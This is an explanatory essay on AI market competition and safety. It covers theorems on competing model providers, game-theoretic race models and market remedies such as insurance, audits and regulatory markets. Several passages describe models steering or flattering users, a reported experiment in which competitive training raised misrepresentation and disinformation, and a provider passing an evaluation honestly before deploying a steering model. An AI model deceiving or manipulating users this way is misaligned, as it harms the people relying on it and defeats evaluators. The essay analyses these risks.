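ETHICS is a collection of moral scenarios. GPT-4.1-mini, playing an ordinary person with common sense, rated the actions in 1,000 of them from 0 to 100, and these ratings represented the user's. GPT-4.1 then reworded the instructions in 100 ways. Each rewording produced a slightly different set of ratings, which represented a provider's. The best weighted average of the providers' ratings had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider's.

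For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the user was the average human viewer and the providers were again 100 rewordings of one instruction. The error fell by about 71%, or 75% when the weights did not have to sum to 1. A simple average did worse than the best single provider on this dataset, so the choice of weights matters. Results were similar with more varied characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst and a fan of action films.

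OpinionQA contains Americans' answers to Pew Research opinion surveys, along with answers from nine language models. The best weighted combination of the models matched individual respondents more closely than any single model did, and the match generally improved with more models.

These results make it plausible that the condition holds when models err in varied ways, but they provide little evidence about commercial motives, because the stand-in providers had none. In the ETHICS test, the same underlying model played the user and all 100 providers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may all gain if people use chatbots more than is good for them, and a bias that every provider shares does not cancel out. The tests also measure average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error, and a doctor may care most about the rare case in which every model is badly wrong.

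*Emergent Alignment via Competition* also computes equilibria for small games with up to six providers. Two sets of payoffs were invented and one came from MovieLens, with each provider given the tastes of fans of one genre. The user's payoff was usually above the theoretical bound and never below it. It sometimes equalled the bound, so the 2ε cannot be improved in general. Adding a second provider brought a significant gain in most cases, which suggests that even a market with few firms could get much of the benefit. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, competition did not always help when the condition failed.

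Real companies may be unable to calculate their best strategies as the simulated providers did. Yachbes and Tardos cite work showing that equilibria with several competing senders of information are computationally hard to find in general. The proof describes an equilibrium but does not show that the market would reach it.

### Many users with different aims

The theorem covers one user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different aims, and the results depend largely on whether a provider can treat users differently. A chatbot that remembers each account holder can follow a separate conversation rule for each person, while an open-weight model, or one used without an account, follows the same rule for everyone.

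The condition now has two parts. Each provider's payoff must be close to a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action. For each user, some weighted combination of the terms that concern her must come close to her payoff. If models are personalised, a provider can offer one user a better rule without changing anything for the others. The argument by deviation then works for each user separately, so all of them end up close to the aligned benchmark. The paper compares this with a 1988 result by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives. Firms that can charge each customer a different price must compete for each one, which drives prices down to cost.

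With a single public model, the guarantee can fail. Suppose two users must each name a secret number between 1 and 25 or pass. A correct answer is worth 1 to a user, a wrong answer 0 and a pass 0.05. A blind guess is worth only 0.04 on average, so uninformed users pass. Two providers know the number. The first gets 0.25 if user 1 answers correctly and 0.75 if user 2 passes, and the second gets the same payoffs with the users swapped.

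If neither provider reveals anything, both users pass and each provider gets 0.75. A provider that revealed the number publicly would inform both users and get only 0.25. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each user gets 0.05 when they could have had 1. Disclosure by both providers is also an equilibrium, because neither could restore the silence alone, but nothing in the market gives them a reason to move from silence to disclosure.

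With personalised models, the providers no longer both keep quiet. The first provider can tell only user 1 the number and collect both rewards, for a total of 1. The second provider then does best by telling user 2. Both users learn the number, and the providers end up with 0.25 each, less than they got by keeping quiet.

The guarantee can still hold for public models under stronger conditions. Each provider's own payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, so that providers want their users to do well, though they may care about some more than others. The two drug makers would not meet this condition. There must also be one conversation rule that is best for every user, such as telling everyone everything. If no such rule exists, a provider can restore personalisation by using the first round of the conversation to ask users who they are, then treating them accordingly.

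New users can disrupt this arrangement. In one of the paper's examples, a single provider informs its only user, who gets the full payoff of 1. Then a second user arrives whom the provider would rather not inform. Because the model is public, the provider stops informing anyone, and the first user's payoff drops to two thirds. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantees no matter who joins.

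Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. The condition for personalised models fitted fairly well and improved as they added models, though some groups, such as very conservative respondents, were harder to match. Errors for the public-model condition were 30 to 40% larger. The guarantee for public models multiplies the error by a factor that grows when no provider cares much about a user. For groups defined by political ideology, that factor was about 7 for the worst-served group with the best single model, and above 10,000 with the worst. At a factor of 7, a user could lose 0.7 out of a possible 1 from an error of 0.05. Adding one or two models reduced the factor by orders of magnitude.

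These results are a problem for anyone who counts on open-weight models to keep providers in check, since such models are the paper's example of a single public rule. The problem may be smaller in practice, because a user with enough skill can retrain an open-weight model for her own purposes, a possibility the analysis leaves out.

### What the theorems assume away

Neither paper's model includes payoffs for people outside the conversation. If the user is a scammer and some weighted average of the providers' aims is close to his own, competition serves him just as well as it serves the doctor. Harm to third parties therefore needs a remedy other than competition.

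Both papers also assume that the user draws the right conclusions from what she reads and picks the model that gives her the highest payoff. If she instead prefers a model that flatters her, providers will compete to flatter her, and personalisation will help them do it.

The proof requires providers to keep the conversation rule that the user tested. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training a model is expensive and its parameters stay fixed once it is deployed. They concede that other theories may fit better as AI agents begin to change over time. Developers already release new models often, which somewhat weakens this defence. A provider could pass the hospital's evaluation with an honest model and replace it with a steering one after the hospital signs the contract.

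The model also omits the cost of entering the market. The number of providers is fixed, and any of them can switch to the aligned rule for free. The original paper assumes that all providers have the same information. The sequel relaxes this assumption, but guarantees the user only what she could get from information that all the relevant providers share.

In the drug-maker example, suppose that A's model always identifies the right drug, while B's does so for only 75% of patients. B's honest model now offers the doctor 0.3. A has to offer only slightly more, so it can push its own drug on about half of the patients who need B's. A then gets 0.75, compared with 0.7 if it were completely honest. The doctor still rightly prefers A's model, because the alternative is worse. The larger a provider's lead in capability, the more it can steer users toward its own aims. Even people who care only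 about alignment therefore have some reason to welcome the short leads at the frontier.

Finally, these theorems assume that providers care about what users do. That fits a drug company or an advertiser better than a developer that charges by the token and mainly wants sales. Wanting sales is harmless as long as the doctor judges accurately, because a developer can then win her only by offering her the best model. It becomes a problem when developers can win customers by something other than good service.

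In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested that case by training two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote competing versions of a text, a simulated audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them, and training reinforced the winning versions. Real people later preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

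The share of that model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts but fell in Llama's. Across tasks and training methods, harmful behaviour increased in about nine cases out of ten, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The models were small and most of the rates were low, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be at the frontier. The audience saw only the pitch and could not try the product. Under those conditions, training a model to win customers also made it somewhat less honest with them.

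## The case that competition makes developers neglect safety

The central argument against competition at the frontier is that safety testing takes time, and a developer that takes that time may lose sales to one that does not. The argument applies even when buyers can judge the finished models well. Most writers who make it worry about a catastrophe that would harm everyone, such as losing control of a powerful model. Their argument is therefore mainly about alignment with society, which the theorems on competing providers do not cover.

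### Why every developer would hurry

Askell and colleagues imagine several companies working on similar systems, where first place is worth more than second, and second more than third. If one company spends less on safety and moves faster, it improves its expected rank and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut their safety spending too. Once they have all done so, their ranks are about the same as before, but their systems are more dangerous. In the worst case, the cuts continue until winning is barely worth anything.

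In a price war, each company similarly cuts its prices because the others do, and all of them earn less. But customers benefit from the lower prices, whereas a race to the bottom on safety hurts the public as well as the companies.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make them pay for more of the harm their unsafe products cause. Frazier blames the same regulation for keeping small drug developers out of the market. Both could be right, in which case regulation helped make competition in the drug industry safer but also reduced the number of competitors.

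In the simplest version of the problem, two companies each choose between developing responsibly and cutting corners. A company's payoff is *a* if both are responsible, *b* if it alone is responsible, *c* if only its rival is, and *d* if neither is. If the company thinks its rival will be responsible with probability *p*, it does best to be responsible when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

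Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation, one for each letter:

1. *High trust.* Each company is confident that the other will cooperate (*p* is high).
2. *Shared upside.* Both gain a lot if both cooperate (*a* is high).
3. *Low exposure.* A company that cooperates alone does not lose much (*b* is not too low).
4. *Low advantage.* A company gains little by cutting corners while its rival is careful (*c* is low).
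5. *Shared downside.* Both do badly if neither cooperates (*d* is low).

For example, suppose *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. A company then does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be responsible doesn't change its choice. But if a fine lowers *c* from 4 to 2, trust matters, because a company will be responsible if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

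Developers are more tempted to neglect safety when they compete closely, because a small gain in speed can change who leads. Leads at the frontier are short, which limits how far a provider can steer its users but also gives each developer more reason to hurry.

Askell and colleagues qualify the premise that developers gain by being first. A late mover can copy the leader's research, learn what customers and regulators want before committing, and adapt more easily when conditions change. They cite research suggesting that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first, and they present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, without predicting them. In AI, cheap open-weight models follow close behind the frontier, so copying evidently works. But copying may make the leader hurry even more, since it has only a few months to profit from each advance.

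*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already presented a small mathematical model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

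A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains δ*se*/μ. Against this, it makes a disaster more likely by δ in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it δ/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

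*s* = μ/(*en*),

or the teams choose total safety if this number is 1 or more. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two other versions, one in which each team knows only its own capabilities and one in which every team knows everybody's. The table shows the results of their formulas when *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

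| What the teams know | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Reducing enmity between teams helps a great deal. With five teams and no knowledge of capabilities, halving enmity lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

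Adding teams lowers the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this version, and the winner out of five is rarely weak.

These results depend heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, however narrowly. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) instead assume that a small lead improves a team's odds without guaranteeing victory. They find that public knowledge is then often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. They also allow the loser's AI, not just the winner's, to cause a disaster. The risk rises the more the loser's precautions matter, partly because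 each team relies on the other to be careful. Both changes bring the model closer to today's market, where a narrow lead does little to decide who wins and any released model can do harm.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

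Wioletta Dziuda explains why in an article published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can make a market with few firms safer, because each firm then has enough to pursue both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore increase risk in such a market.

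A forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a simpler model to ask when both sides could agree to stop. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. Winning is worth *W*, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −*W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*D* to both sides. The builder loses control with probability *q*. If only one side builds, it gets (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only when

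*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The table gives one side's payoff above and below the threshold, with *W* = 1 and *D* = 9.

| Chance of losing control | Neither builds | Only this side builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 |

At 5%, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both build and end up worse off than if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is the better choice only if the rival builds too, so if each side trusts the other to refrain, neither has a reason to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. The main difficulty is then checking that the rival has stopped.

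In the model, a world without superintelligence is worth 0, which leaves out whatever people would lose by waiting. The model also works less well when the two sides disagree about the danger. If one side thinks the risk is 2%, it will build regardless, and a rival who thinks the risk is 20% will then build as well.

### Slowing down without a government

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether profit-seeking firms could do this without government intervention.

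In one model, two firms can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Under restraint, the leading firm stops when its development is a chosen distance ahead of safety progress and waits, while a firm that is behind always races to catch up. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, but a race remains possible even if safety progresses almost as fast as development.

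Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. In a race that unfolds over time, a firm that knows its rival is speeding up can respond, which discourages the rival from speeding up in the first place. This goes against the advice to keep rivals ignorant of each other. Developers today test models internally before release, so they can hide new capabilities during that period.

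The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Restraint would be easier if they also cared about the people a disaster would harm. But they would still have to believe that the danger is high, and a trailing newcomer would keep racing even if the leaders had paused.

### Why two rivals may be worse than ten

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concludes that the danger comes from having a rival at all, and that two may be the worst number of developers.

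In his model, *N* players each choose how loosely to restrict a technology, such as how much an AI may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past an unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and stronger technology improves a player's chance of winning.

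A player that is stricter than its loosest rival can relax without adding any danger, so it does. All players therefore end up equally loose. A level of looseness *x* below the maximum can be stable only if

α(*N* − 1)π / (*N*(*N* + π)) ≤ ε(*x*).

The left side measures the temptation to loosen restrictions a little further:

- *N* is the number of players.
- π is the value of winning to the player who wants it most, as a multiple of the loss from a catastrophe. If π = 0.1, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.
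- α measures how decisive an advantage is. If one of two players has technology 10% stronger than its rival's, it wins 57% of the time when α = 3 and 95% of the time when α = 30.

On the right, ε(*x*) is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls if everyone's limit starts at *x* and one player loosens its own by 1%. When the temptation is larger, the players reach a more dangerous level before fear stops them.

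The table shows the left side for different numbers of players. The last column shows the resulting risk for π = 0.1 and α = 30, using Polborn's example in which risk rises in proportion to looseness.

| Players | Left side, π = 1 | Left side, π = 0.1 | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167α | 0.0238α | 42% |
| 3 | 0.167α | 0.0215α | 39% |
| 5 | 0.133α | 0.0157α | 32% |
| 10 | 0.082α | 0.0089α | 21% |

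A player with many rivals is less likely to win the prize by making its technology slightly stronger. But a catastrophe hurts that player just as much no matter how many others it also kills. As the number of rivals grows, the gain from recklessness therefore shrinks faster than the harm.

For a single player the left side is zero, so a monopolist takes no risk. This result assumes that a player without rivals wins the prize whatever it builds, and so gains nothing from stronger technology. That assumption seems too favorable to monopolists, because a real one could earn more from a more capable model and might take some risk to get it.

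The result for larger numbers also depends on holding π fixed, but π belongs to the most eager player, and each newcomer might be more eager than anyone already there. If two players with π = 0.1 become five, one of them with π = 1, the left side rises from 0.0238α to 0.133α. Polborn's model therefore supports adding developers only if they are no more reckless than the existing ones. The safer outcomes also require some coordination, because it is always stable for everyone to be as reckless as possible. A player whose rivals are all reckless only hurts its own chances by being careful.

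### How much slower would developers go together?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how rivalry affects the length and risk of the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three labs racing, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power each lab spent on capability research to serve the labs' joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%.

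Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He chooses how strongly speed affects the prize so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. At that pace, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses account for less than a tenth of the incentive to keep racing, and the contest for the prize has to account for the rest. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether the real contest is that strong.

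The benefit of slowing down also depends on how safety research works. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%, no matter how capable the models being studied are. If researchers learn mostly by working with more capable models, as Wildavsky's argument for trial and error suggests, waiting would help less. Gan also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting almost six years for the same capabilities, so the common rule is best only for the labs.

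He finds that one lab slowing down achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. Spending on safety is a weak substitute for slowing down. Even if every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. He therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on the speed of development. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

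In the main version of Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. He assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. As labs enter, each one accounts for a smaller share of that danger and reduces it less by slowing down alone. If each lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Polborn gets the opposite result because danger in his model depends only on the least cautious player, so an extra player does not in itself add danger.

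In Gan's model, if every lab published all its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Real open-weight releases fall well short of this, since developers publish with a delay and keep much of their research private.

Competition looks better for safety in an economic model without a race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a supply chain in which one provider sells a language model to competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider, however, may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Frontier developers are in the provider's position when they sell access to their models, so competition could make a customer-service chatbot less offensive without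 making the underlying model any safer.

### Fewer developers, or only one

Some of these authors conclude that there should be fewer frontier developers. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation or a cautious public competitor can improve welfare in some circumstances. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. A government project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

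Developers could also consolidate voluntarily. Askell and colleagues recount that OpenAI promised in 2018 to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did.

Whether fewer rivals would reduce the risk depends on which model is closer to the truth. In the examples above, going from five rivals to two lowers the risk from 67% to 42% in Armstrong's model with public capabilities, but raises it from 32% to 42% in Polborn's. The two-rival case matters because mergers within countries could easily leave one American project facing one Chinese project. RAND's model of competing states suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development. A national monopoly might therefore end the race between companies but not the more dangerous race between countries.

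A single project for the whole world would avoid this, but it would concentrate a great deal of power. The race models barely account for that drawback, because they count a safe AI as a success whatever its owner does with it. A sole provider would also have no rival to stop it from steering its users, and Askell and colleagues expect it to face weaker market pressure to be safe. Even milder intervention could entrench the companies that already lead, as critics of the September calls for pacing have warned.

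Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that AI firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This would explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. But a firm that wanted protection from newcomers might ask for the same rules, so developers' support for regulation does not show whether it would protect the public or the developers.

Consolidation would also reduce the variety of approaches. Polborn concludes that a diversity of developers is not necessarily bad for safety, and Frazier would go further, since he values a decentralised market for its many experiments. The race models may undervalue variety because the developers in them know which precautions work and only decide how many to take. If nobody knows which precautions work, a single project might carefully apply the wrong ones. But more experiments also mean more chances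 for one to go irreversibly wrong.

Developers could instead cooperate on safety and compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues emphasise that what they mean by cooperation does not require companies to stop competing. They compare two industry bodies, one for American nuclear power and one for chemicals. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor its programme and impose sanctions. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, would use liability to change developers' payoffs, and argues that the race will stop only if they bear the cost of ruin themselves.

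Finally, AI companies may compete indefinitely to stay slightly ahead, as Askell and colleagues suggest, rather than for a single prize that ends the contest, as in the models by Armstrong, Polborn and Gan. They would still have a reason to hurry, but because they would meet repeatedly, each could reward a careful rival and retaliate against a reckless one. Askell and colleagues also cite research suggesting that such races tend to produce one entrenched leader, which then has less reason to trade safety for speed. Frontier AI shows little sign of this so far, since the lead still changes hands often.

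Building AGI first may also be worth less than developers and governments think. The website Keep the Future Human argues that the state that built AGI probably could not control it and would not gain power from it. If developers and governments came to believe this, they would have much less reason to race. But as long as they expect winning to bring a decisive advantage, they may race even if they are wrong.

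## The case that markets need audits, insurance and liability to work

Some writers accept that competition tempts developers to neglect safety, but would rather change the incentives than reduce the number of developers. They think competition can improve safety once buyers get reliable information about models and developers pay for the harm they cause.

Adler (2025), in *Clear-Eyed AI*, would pair the "race to the top" with higher minimum safety practices for every developer. Anthropic popularised the idea of this race, in which one developer makes safety a selling point and its rivals have to match it. Adler agrees that this sometimes happens. When customers complain that they can't trust a model, its developer hurries to fix it, and the fix puts pressure on other companies. But this pressure does not ensure that every developer is safe enough. Meta published its first safety framework,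 a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, 17 months after Anthropic did.

A floor would also reduce the reward for skipping safeguards. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites reports that guardrails take up 5 to 16% of the computing cost of running leading models. A developer that drops them can use the savings to cut its prices. If every developer must have guardrails, none can gain this advantage.

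CNAS doubts that rigid rules can keep up with the technology and would rather make firms bear the costs of their safety failures. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four ways to do this: insurance, audits, procurement standards and investors' checks on the companies they fund. It doesn't claim that markets alone can protect society.

Both papers rely heavily on cautious business customers. Tomei and colleagues express this caution in a formula for the value of an AI project to a firm:

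value = *E* − λσ.

*E* is the expected return, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of uncertainty), and λ is how much the firm dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a project has an expected return of $1 million and a standard deviation of $600,000. A firm with λ = 2 values it at −$200,000 and turns it down. If better testing halves the standard deviation, the same project is worth $400,000 to the firm. A developer can therefore win customers by making its model's failures more predictable, even if the average return stays the same.

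The formula counts only the firm's own returns, so harm to outsiders matters only if the firm expects to pay for it. Tomei and colleagues also point out that poor information can make buyers too timid or, especially when enthusiasm for AI is high, too bold. CNAS expects businesses and governments to demand more safety than individual consumers, who are unlikely to consider the risks their chatbot poses to society.

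### Insurance

An insurer can reward safety by charging careful customers less. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements.

Suppose a company that sells an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of an incident costing $10 million. Its expected loss is $200,000 a year. A monitoring system that costs $100,000 a year would lower the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $50,000. If the insurer charges each customer its expected loss, monitoring lowers the premium by $150,000, so the company buys the system and saves a net $50,000 a year.

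But if the insurer cannot tell whether the company has monitoring, the premium is the same either way. The company then saves nothing by buying a monitoring system, because the insurer pays for any incident. An uninsured company would have bought the system to protect itself, so insurance has made it less careful, which economists call moral hazard.

The insurer may also lose its best customers through adverse selection. If half of its customers have monitoring anyway, the average expected loss is $125,000, and a careful company charged that amount pays two and a half times its own expected loss. Some careful companies cancel their policies, which pushes the premium towards $200,000 for those that remain.

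*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that AI insurers face these problems. They cannot see which models their customers run, how the customers govern them, or whether the claimed controls exist.

Insurance against cyberattacks is the closest precedent. Tomei and colleagues consider it encouraging because insurers can lower premiums for firms with good security and refuse those without it. CSIS, however, argues that the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers could therefore price the risk but do little to reduce it.

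Customers who share a model are also harder to insure, because one failure can cause losses for all of them at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. But if all 1,000 rely on the same model and its failures affect all of them or none, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

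Some major insurers have excluded AI from their general liability policies because they struggle to quantify the risk. In May 2026, CNAS reported that a few companies offered specialist AI cover, but it considered this market underdeveloped. One of these companies, Armilla, claims in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that it uses outside evaluations and certification when deciding whom to insure and at what price. This would supply some of the missing verification, though the claim is part of Armilla's own marketing. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard Armilla mentions, covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe.

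The exclusions may do some good, because a business without insurance cover bears its own losses and so has more reason to choose a reliable model. It can also ask the developer to bear the risk. According to Tomei and colleagues, some AI providers have resorted to offering customers unlimited indemnities against losses in order to keep up sales. That puts the cost on a company that can change the model. But a cautious business may not use AI at all, which worries both CNAS and CSIS.

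Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a reply arguing that insurers could do more to reduce harm than the pair expect, but only if others intervene to help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists what insurers would need, including incident data, models of catastrophes, safety standards and ways to monitor customers. It cites Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, as a precedent. Insurers have little of what they need for AI today, so Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about the next few years, even if insurance could eventually do more.

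### Audits and certification

In an audit, an outside examiner checks a company's claims about its products or internal controls. The auditor can inspect confidential material and publish only the conclusions, so buyers learn something about a model without the developer revealing its technology. In the earlier formula, a good audit raises *b*, the part of a safeguard's benefit that the buyer notices, towards the full benefit *u*.

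Tomei and colleagues cite a list of 43 questionable practices, short of misconduct, that AI researchers use to misrepresent what their systems can do. They also describe how Zoom hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, after weaknesses in its video-calling software threatened its reputation during the pandemic. Zoom later improved its encryption. Zoom's problems were already public, so it had an obvious reason to want a thorough audit, but a developer whose model has an undiscovered fault may prefer an auditor who won't find it.

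The usual objection to audits is that developers pay their own auditors. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $2 million a year and would replace a strict one. The auditor also expects $10 million in future fees from other clients, which it would lose if people discovered that it had passed a dangerous model. Passing the model earns the auditor $2 million and costs it, on average, $10 million times the chance of discovery, so it is profitable only if that chance is below 20%.

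### Regulatory markets

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a system in which private regulators would compete for clients. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes how it would work. The government sets safety targets and licenses private companies to regulate developers. Every developer has to hire one of these regulators, which may have the power to impose fines, require audits or revoke licences. Regulators have a reason to find better ways of testing models, because developers can choose which regulator to hire and the government can reward regulators that meet its targets.

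Regulators might compete by being lenient. Bova and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how the government should pay these regulators.

Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing, which lowers its payoff by 1. In the main example, a regulator catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time if it invests and never if it doesn't. Developers see this decision before choosing how careful to be. They gain speed by neglecting safety but lose some of that advantage if the regulator catches them. In the cases that matter most, they develop safely if their regulator has invested and unsafely if it hasn't.

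A bounty scheme pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe developer. A good regulator scares its clients into behaving safely, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. A vigilant scheme, as Bova and colleagues call it, pays every regulator in advance and takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. The table shows a regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2.

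| Scheme | Regulator invests in testing | Regulator does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty scheme, regulators learn not to invest in testing and developers stay unsafe. The vigilant scheme makes investing worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the cost of testing. A fixed payment would give regulators no reason to test, because they would receive it either way and could save the cost by not testing.

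Under the vigilant scheme, if developers get used to behaving safely whatever their regulator does, the regulator earns 0.2 by investing and 1.2 by doing nothing. Some regulators therefore become complacent, which allows unsafe behaviour to return. Larger payments would keep more regulators alert but would also lead them to slow down developers when the risk is low.

The scheme also depends on the government detecting what the regulators miss. In the example, an idle regulator always loses its payment. If the government noticed only a quarter of the failures, an idle regulator would keep its payment three times out of four, and the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would itself need a strong capacity to monitor AI. They still find that regulatory markets balance safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation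 does when the risks are uncertain.

Bova and colleagues' model has 50 developers and 50 regulators, who learn by copying whoever is most successful. Frontier AI has far fewer developers, and they concede that large companies may plan further ahead. But the problem with bounties doesn't depend on copying, because a regulator that plans ahead can also foresee having nobody to catch.

### California's audit laws

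California adopted a weaker version of this idea when its governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must disclose their proposed methods, and designated organisations must report their methods and funding each year.

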